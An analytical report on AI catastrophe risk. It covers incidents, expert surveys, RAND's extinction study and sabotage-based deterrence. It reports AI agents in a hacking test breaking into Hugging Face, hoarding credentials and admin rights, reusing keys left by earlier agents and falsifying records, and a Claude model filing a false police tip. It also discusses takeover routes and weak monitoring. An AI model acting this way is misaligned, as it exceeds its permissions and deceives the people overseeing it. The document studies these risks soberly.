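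In one of these cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that they were angry it took two months for anyone to detect and report the tip, a delay they called "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, but the delay is more worrying because a company that takes two months to discover a minor action might be equally slow to discover a serious one.

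Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR assessed this claim in October in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

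An official could quote this review accurately to support either side. It is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but largely because their capabilities are limited. That reason will no longer hold as models improve, and METR found little else that could take its place.

### How much of the larger argument the incidents support

The argument for loss of control requires capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, seek power as a result, gain it, and cannot be dislodged. The evidence for the early steps is now strong. Agents make long plans, and some break rules that they understand. In the July incident, impossible tasks unintentionally gave agents a reason to break the rules. The incident also supports Carlsmith's suggestion that copies of an AI system could coordinate on a large scale. Hundreds of agents with separate assignments formed a working organisation within three days, and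 none of the agents that METR studied reported it.

The evidence on power-seeking is mixed. The agents collected credentials, computing resources and administrator rights because these might be useful later, as instrumental convergence predicts. The events of July come closer than anything before them to the clear example of power-seeking that was still missing when *Institutional AI* appeared in January. But these agents were taking a hacking test, which measured their skill at gaining access. Their interest in access also seems to have depended on whether it could help their score. The most active early coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no connection to the test, although it may have run out of time. Some agents that lost their access just noted this and waited for it to return.

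None of this shows a lasting goal. An agent whose goal is to pass a test has no obvious use for power after the test is over. But the access agents gain could outlast them. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. A series of agents with short-term goals might therefore build up access that none of them had planned to keep.

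Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, expect dangerous AI systems to be indifferent to people rather than hostile, so the lack of hostility is less reassuring than it sounds. The agents in July showed no wish to harm Hugging Face and attacked it to look for something that might be useful.

There is very little evidence that such systems could disempower humanity. The agents broke into well-defended computers, but they ran on OpenAI's machines, under reduced safeguards, and their operation collapsed when most of their runs ended and Hugging Face revoked their access. They did not control factories, weapons or money on a large scale, and they did not have to hold out against governments trying to remove them. A break-in that lasted a few days provides almost no evidence about whether a loss of control could be permanent.

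The incident should change someone's opinion only to the extent that one theory predicts it better than another. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that current training methods will eventually produce systems that seek power on a catastrophic scale. If the events of July were twice as likely in that case as otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. If ordinary cheating on impossible tasks explains them just as well, the estimate should not change. The estimate should move much further for a reader whose confidence depended on the belief that capable models would generally do as they were told.

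Some future observations would be far more informative. The case for existential risk would become stronger if agents pursued the same unapproved aim across unrelated tasks, gave up reward to protect that aim, resisted shutdown when staying on did not help with their assignment, or engaged in sustained deception of people rather than automated scorers. The case would weaken if rule-breaking kept falling as models became more capable, including in situations they could not recognise as tests, and if agents that came across a scheme like the one in July routinely reported it. OpenAI could learn a good deal by repeating the July test in a properly sealed environment with only solvable tasks. If the agents then kept to their assignments, the "outlier" explanation would gain support, but if they still sought access they did not need, that explanation would be much harder to defend.

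## How likely do researchers and security practitioners think a catastrophe is?

AI researchers, forecasters and security officials have given widely differing estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. In one study, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at about 0.1 per cent. Estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because surveys use different definitions of catastrophe, ranging from a hundred billion dollars of damage to human extinction. Comparing the percentages alone is therefore misleading.

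### AI researchers

The best-known figure, 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals, and 2,778 took part. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of those who answered gave 5 per cent or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that adapted the question, gives the survey's mean as 16.2 per cent among 1,321 respondents, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. The question set no deadline and also covered futures in which people survive without power, but headlines reported the result as a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

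Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey never specified how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at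 least one survey should include the question.

Dietterich's point about assumptions does not apply to the 5 per cent figure, since that question did not tell respondents what machines to expect. The missing mechanism is a bigger problem, because respondents who had never thought about the subject had to produce a number on the spot, and 5 per cent is a natural way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

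Only about one in seven of the invited researchers took part, so the result may depend on who chose to reply. If just 30 per cent of those invited would have given 5 per cent or more, but they were a little over twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the survey would still have found that half of respondents gave 5 per cent or more. Nobody knows whether the real bias was this large, or in which direction it was.

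Researchers rarely mention existential risk when they describe their worries about AI in their own words. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Alignment and control accounted for 4 per cent, and disempowerment for 1 per cent. Some people who gave those last two answers may have had an existential danger in mind, but together with those who named existential risk they make up at most 8.4 per cent.

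This result is compatible with AI Impacts' because the two surveys asked different things. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance thinks it probably won't happen, and may well worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The answers to the open question indicate what is on researchers' minds, while AI Impacts' figure indicates what they say when asked about extinction. Neither result shows that researchers dismiss the danger or that it preoccupies them.

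Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.) Of these experts, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

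Field finds that expert opinion falls into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, while others see advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Instrumental convergence is one of the arguments for the second view, but 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

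The evidence for that explanation is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. When Field gave participants a short text on the subject, their opinions hardly changed. About one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

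### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to get better estimates by having forecasters debate one another in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another over four months. Ezra Karger of the institute explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people today, within five years.

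The median AI expert gave AI a 12 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100. The median superforecaster gave it 2.13 per cent, and thought nuclear weapons about twice as likely to cause one. All these forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT, so the same people may think differently now.

The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, which produced the estimates of 20 per cent from the worried group and 0.12 per cent from the sceptics for an existential catastrophe by 2100. All of the worried participants were experts in the field, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The organisers gave both groups the same strict definition of existential catastrophe. It meant extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world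 economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year. A permanent tyranny over billions of productive subjects would not have counted, though Ord would call it an existential catastrophe.

The most useful recent figures come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers the 19 May to 10 June 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey again asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, but this time experts had to give separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. An expert who accepted both numbers and thought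 these two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities would put the overall risk at 6 per cent.

Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore about the speed of AI progress, which people can observe over time. The rest is harder to settle. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a smaller disaster, defined as an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 per cent, so superforecasters' scepticism about the largest catastrophes does not extend to AI harm in general.

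### National security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Eighty-seven per cent had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. Among those with government experience, 47 per cent had served in the Defense Department and 36 per cent in the State Department, so the sample includes many people who have worked in diplomacy. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who collaborated on the survey, says her organisation had found this group very hard to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

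IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered each participant $150. All were based in the United States, and 93 per cent had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such a sample probably contains too many people who consider AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, partnered with IST and supported the survey.

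The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent. A quarter of respondents put it at 15 per cent or lower, and another quarter at 75 per cent or higher. IST has not always described this result accurately. Its press release, Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), presents the 33 per cent as the share of respondents who expect a loss of control. Mauro records Tkeshelashvili saying at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, which a median of 33 per cent does not support.

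The press release also describes the outcome as AI operating beyond human control with no way to regain it, while the report says only that AI is operating outside human control. An agent that escaped but was brought back under control two days later would fit the report's description but not the press release's, and respondents may have differed over which outcome they were estimating.

Their estimates for mass death were much lower. Twenty-six per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and 40 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance. A majority put the chance of extinction within the next fifty years below 1 per cent. Many of these practitioners therefore think that people could well lose control of AI but that humanity would very probably survive. The argument for existential risk also depends on that loss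 of control becoming permanent or lethal, and most respondents are unconvinced, at least about extinction.

IST's most quoted finding is that 61 per cent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in return for the benefits of American leadership in AI. This covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. About 25 of them put the risk above their limit, nine put both in the same range, and 22 put the risk below it. The 61 per cent is therefore 34 of the 111 respondents. Nearly a quarter of respondents were too uncertain to name an acceptable level. Others named very different levels: 35 per cent would accept only a chance below 1 per cent, and 12 per cent would accept a chance of 20 per cent or more.

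Respondents' median forecast for AGI was 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people said that AGI would never lead to it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but that depends on which forecasters and which definition of AGI one uses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for a more demanding definition. Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable warning signs would come first, and several pointed out that the government has no procedure for acting on one.

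The title of the press release, "Safety Takes a Back Seat", comes from one respondent's prediction that safety would continue to come second to the rapid deployment of AI. Only 29 per cent of the group themselves favoured speed over safety, while 32 per cent favoured safety and 38 per cent preferred a balance. Only one in ten wanted developers to prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build. The prediction does have support in official policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026: the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

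Respondents worried most about adversaries misusing AI, which 72 per cent ranked among the top three threats that AI poses to American security. By comparison, 39 per cent put people gradually ceding agency to AI systems in their top three. They ranked international coordination last among the ways of reducing catastrophic risk, behind technical measures such as testing, though 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

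The survey closed on 15 July 2026, one day before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results. The incidents might have raised the estimates for loss of control more than those for extinction, since the agents escaped their restrictions but killed nobody. The survey would have to be repeated to find out.

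### Foreign policy experts

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, surveyed its members and a network of foreign policy institutes in other countries between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses. Of those who gave their details, 84 per cent were based in North America and 41 per cent were 65 or older. Some 73 per cent considered themselves familiar with international relations or global governance, but only 39 per cent with technical developments in AI.

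CFR did not publish a probability of extinction. It asked respondents to rate how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, on a scale from a patchwork of competing national systems to enforced common rules. More than 80 per cent chose the more fragmented half of the scale. Only 5 per cent thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Respondents most often named a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding multilateral agreement.

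The survey did not measure existential risk, but its findings are relevant to it. Several of the ways humanity could survive that Cappelen and colleagues describe, above all a worldwide ban, require the kind of common rules that these experts do not expect. The experts doubt that governments will act, and that doubt could be justified whether the danger is large or small.

*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that more than 70 per cent of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results support a weaker claim. More than 70 per cent thought that an accident would make governance more coherent if one happened, and respondents gave a binding treaty similar odds of doing so. People would also have to survive the accident and be able to learn from it.

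### What the numbers can tell a decision-maker

Estimates can depend more on which outcome experts are asked about than on which experts are asked. MIT Sloan describes a study from late 2025 in which researchers asked 272 international experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study counted a million deaths, or a financial loss of $100 billion, as a catastrophe. The experts judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing one within five years. These estimates are far higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's results, in which the median expert put the risk by 2030 at 1 per cent or less.

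| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | Median 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
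| US security practitioners, 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
| The same | AI kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| The same | Extinction within fifty years | Most respondents gave less than 1% |
| International AI experts, 2025 (MIT Sloan) | A million deaths or a $100 billion loss within five years | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

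Who answers can matter just as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of AI Impacts' question to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard before the speakers began. The median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure. Small changes in wording and two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event on existential risk are likely to be worried already. Surveys that recruit through the networks of AI safety organisations may have the same bias to a lesser degree.

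No group has a track record of predicting events of this kind. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* makes clear that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a short time. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred ordinary events a 10 per cent chance, anyone can check whether about ten of them happen. The century happens only once, so its outcome can't establish whether 2 or 12 per cent was the better estimate.

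Forecasts about AI progress can at least be checked within a few years. If AI advances faster than experts expected, a decision-maker has reason to give more weight to their risk estimates for rapid progress. The decision-maker would learn much less from that error about whether the experts are right that rapid progress would be five times as dangerous.

For some decisions, the exact probability hardly matters. Suppose a cheap measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. On average, it would save 40 million lives if the risk is 10 per cent, 8 million if it is 2 per cent, and 400,000 if it is 0.1 per cent. A government would have good reason to adopt it in every case. But an expensive measure, such as halting frontier AI development for a decade, might be worthwhile at 10 per cent and not at 0.1 per cent, and a minister cannot determine from the surveys which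 figure to use.

The result of this sum depends as much on the assumption that the measure would halve the risk as on the probability, and the surveys provide much less evidence about that assumption. The MIT study comes closest to addressing it. When its experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic precautions, the number of risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. The remaining five included weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power.

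## What have security analysts concluded about the extinction claim?

Most of the practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology put the chance of human extinction within fifty years below 1 per cent. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, examines what would prevent extinction. It asks whether an AI that set out to kill every human could succeed, but does not address whether any AI would try.

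### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Vermeer writes in Scientific American that he and his colleagues doubted whether forecasts of the probability of extinction were much use to policymakers. They instead tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They looked for such a scenario in nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately making the climate uninhabitable).

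The size of the human population makes extinction much harder to cause than mass death. If 4,000 survivors could revive the species, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in every two million to bring humanity near extinction. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be far worse than any in history but would still leave about 80 million people alive.

Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

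The researchers were less sure about pathogens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that they could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but that they "cannot rule out the possibility". Isolated communities would again be the main obstacle, and an AI would have to reach them while the people who ran its power stations and data centres were dying.

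Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks people could adapt to ordinary climate change, even if AI made it worse, by moving as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would help to cause it. Someone would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale without international monitors noticing.

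The results are therefore less reassuring than the usual summary, which is that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone. Of the three routes, the team ruled out one, could not decide about another, and found that the third could cause extinction but might have little to do with AI. The team also examined the routes mainly one at a time. Survivors of one catastrophe would be much more vulnerable to the next, and the team acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine the routes.

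In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The list gives governments indicators to watch. By late 2026 AI agents had broken into computer systems and falsified records of their actions, which is relevant to the second and third items. The fourth looks much further away, because data centres still depend on human technicians, electricity workers and chip factories.

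Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic monitoring and invest in AI safety research. Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone.

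### The argument over RAND's method

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise awareness of such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would use only three known methods, and that the researchers were in effect trying to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves.

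The reply's main argument is that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. It might also manipulate people into not resisting, or hire them with stolen money.

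One commenter objected that the reply should have named a strategy that would work. The commenter argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the reply had unfairly shifted the discussion from extinction to loss of control, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The response was that control makes killing much easier, because a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as past genocides have shown, and that an AI that could not be removed would not need to hurry.

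Asking for a workable method is reasonable when a government has to decide what to guard against, but it is a poor test of whether the danger exists. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to name the winning moves. This comparison only partly supports the Observatory's position, because the grandmaster's advantage is well established and winning at chess doesn't require physical resources such as factories. The physical obstacles that RAND identified would apply to any opponent, however intelligent.

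The Rotterdam example has a similar weakness. The Dutch surrendered to a state that already had an army, and an AI would first have to acquire something comparable. The occupation also ended after five years, when foreign armies drove the Germans out. Nobody outside could rescue humanity from a worldwide takeover, but taking over the world would be much harder than conquering a small neighbour.

The Observatory's argument about the order of events is stronger. In describing the obstacles to extinction, RAND assumes that people still run the world and would fight back. Its researchers say, for example, that nobody could carry out geoengineering on a lethal scale unintentionally, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. An AI that had already taken control would not need to hide it. It might not need to aim for extinction either, since people have exterminated many species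 by taking over their habitats, without wishing to harm them.

RAND's work is therefore good evidence that a sudden attempt to kill everyone would face great obstacles. It provides much less evidence about extinction after a takeover, and almost none about a future in which people survive but are permanently disempowered. Someone who uses the broad definition of existential risk could accept all of RAND's findings and still be worried.

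### AI beside asteroids and nuclear war

Lathrop and Moon had already worked on a wider RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, an assessment that Congress required in 2022. That study, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), compared AI with five other hazards on how likely each was and how good the evidence was.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
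|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record of past impacts, plus observations of nearby objects |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that eruptions occur, but poor knowledge of when, where and with what global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
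| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure; human behaviour raises the likelihood | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

The table shows why officials find AI so difficult to rank. A large asteroid strike has about a one-in-100,000 chance of happening in any given century. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century would be a hundred times higher. But the asteroid figure is based on evidence from craters and telescopes, while any figure for AI is someone's judgement. AI will therefore rank last for a risk manager who trusts only measured risks, but it may rank first for one who accepts expert estimates.

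Willis and colleagues treat AI mostly as making other dangers worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They also say it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might lead to human disempowerment. They plot "unaligned artificial general intelligence" separately from AI's effects on existing risks when comparing the hazards. A government study had included the loss-of-control argument by 2024, though without estimating the probability of losing control.

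Their list of possible responses includes pausing AI development until safety protocols are in place, which is unusual for a government-sponsored document. It also includes human oversight of high-risk decisions and keeping the ability to modify or withdraw AI systems after an adverse outcome. For each of the five other hazards, they list ways to improve response and recovery, such as stockpiling food or evacuating people. For AI, they mark this category "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

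Willis and colleagues recommend plans and strategies for risks that can be assessed on adequate evidence, and more research on the others. This is sensible for volcanoes, which will not change while scientists study them, but riskier for AI, because developers may build much more capable systems before the research is finished. They partly allow for this by also recommending that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve.

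The State Department commissioned a much more alarming study from Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises on AI security. The company published it in March 2024 after interviewing more than 200 people, including government officials, AI researchers and employees of leading AI companies. It warned that the most advanced systems could, in the worst case, threaten human survival, and it stressed the dangers of using AI as a weapon and of losing control over it. Its proposals included a new federal agency and a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model.

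The two studies differ partly because they used different methods. Interviews are a good way to learn what insiders fear but may not say in public, and Gladstone's account was useful evidence of unease inside the companies. But an argument does not become stronger because 200 people repeat it, and interviews do not test whether an AI could overcome the physical obstacles that RAND later examined.

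The State Department said that Gladstone's report did not represent the views of the US government, and RAND's assessment carries a similar disclaimer about the Department of Homeland Security. The two studies show that both departments thought the extinction claim worth paying someone to examine, but not whether the US government accepts it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Other strategists accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic and ask how rival states would react to one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) analyze the danger in terms of deterrence, in which a state prevents an action by threatening a response. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

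Some security analysts argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the result. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project without first deciding whether alignment is possible. This makes the argument easier to accept for officials who doubt that machines will have dangerous goals of their own.

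The fear of domination comes from what Hendrycks and colleagues call "superweapons", such as a defence that could stop every incoming missile and so remove the threat of retaliation. They point out that governments have considered preventive action out of such fears before. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

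Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. A government might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those failed, physically damage the data centres. If every major power knows that its rivals can do this, none will dare to bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

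To make the standoff more stable, they want states to agree on escalation ladders, which set out in advance how a response would grow more severe. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals see more of what happens inside them. The wider strategy includes keeping advanced chips and the files that make up powerful models away from terrorists, and using AI to strengthen a country's own economy and armed forces. That last aim is in tension with deterrence, because a rival may not be able to tell whether a country is trying to stay competitive or to dominate.

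In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it threatens to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. They consider it closer to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They describe MAIM as a way to gain some years in which states could develop more reliable verification.

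### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Several strategists criticized the proposal. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND questioned whether the threat would work at all. Other critics have focused on what would trigger an attack, how anyone would know the trigger had occurred, and what would happen next.

A threat deters best when the other side knows what will trigger it. The trigger is obvious for nuclear weapons but harder to define for AI, which improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, objects that recursion might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or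 years. They also argue that a vague threat can work. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold.

That reply is reasonable for deliberate attacks, because a government knows when it is trying to destroy a power grid. It is weaker for AI research, which a country may pursue for ordinary commercial reasons. A rival would have to judge when AI had gone from doing some of a leading company's research to doing all of it, and the company itself might not be certain.

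This is made worse because it is difficult to see inside a rival's laboratories. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival has begun a dangerous project. Its adversary's intelligence service would detect such a project 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. An alarm would then be correct only about 27 per cent of the time, so nearly three-quarters of the attacks launched in response to alarms would be mistakes. If better intelligence reduced the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, an alarm would be correct about 79 per cent of the time.

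In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects the two sides to watch each other with near-paranoid intensity. He and his RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which a state might start a war because it misread its rival's progress. He also thinks that MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, and a doctrine that makes first strikes routine would reverse that logic.

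Critics also doubt that the threat is credible. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more vulnerable, because data centres are huge and hard to bury, laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt. They may be right about a project concentrated in a few places. But the threat itself gives a government reason to disperse and protect its computers, which would bring the situation closer to the one Mazarr describes.

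Rehman and colleagues object that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a government. Suppose it thinks its rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping its programme. It still has a one-in-five chance of success if it continues and none if it gives up, so the threat will change its decision only if sabotage would make it lose more than the programme itself. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop the race, because a state that had to defend its laboratories would have less to spend on research, and one that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

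In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford breaks the case for MAIM into several claims, the first of which is that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain such a decisive advantage, partly because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. This is a version of the dispute over the intelligence explosion, and if David Thorstad is right that progress gets harder as it continues, states have much less reason to consider sabotage.

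Hendrycks and Khoja's general answer is that the critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence. They argue that states would fear one another's projects even without MAIM, and that clear threats would be safer than unplanned ones. They are right that their proposal does not create the underlying danger, but an official doctrine can still add to it. Once governments have prepared the attacks and told their officials to expect them, a frightened leader has a quicker and more familiar way to start a war.

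### From preventing failure to surviving it

Mazarr proposes relying on resilience instead of threats. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no single moment would allow a country to dominate. The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch for dangerous developments, and keep up with each other's progress. They would also protect their infrastructure well enough to survive an attack and respond. He concedes that leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might act on that belief even if it was wrong.

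Mazarr thinks the greater danger is a series of separate incidents, some caused by people misusing AI and others by systems that have escaped control. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description. His proposal is much less provocative than MAIM, but it depends heavily on his forecast of gradual change. If automated research produces a sudden leap, promises and stronger power grids may not be enough.

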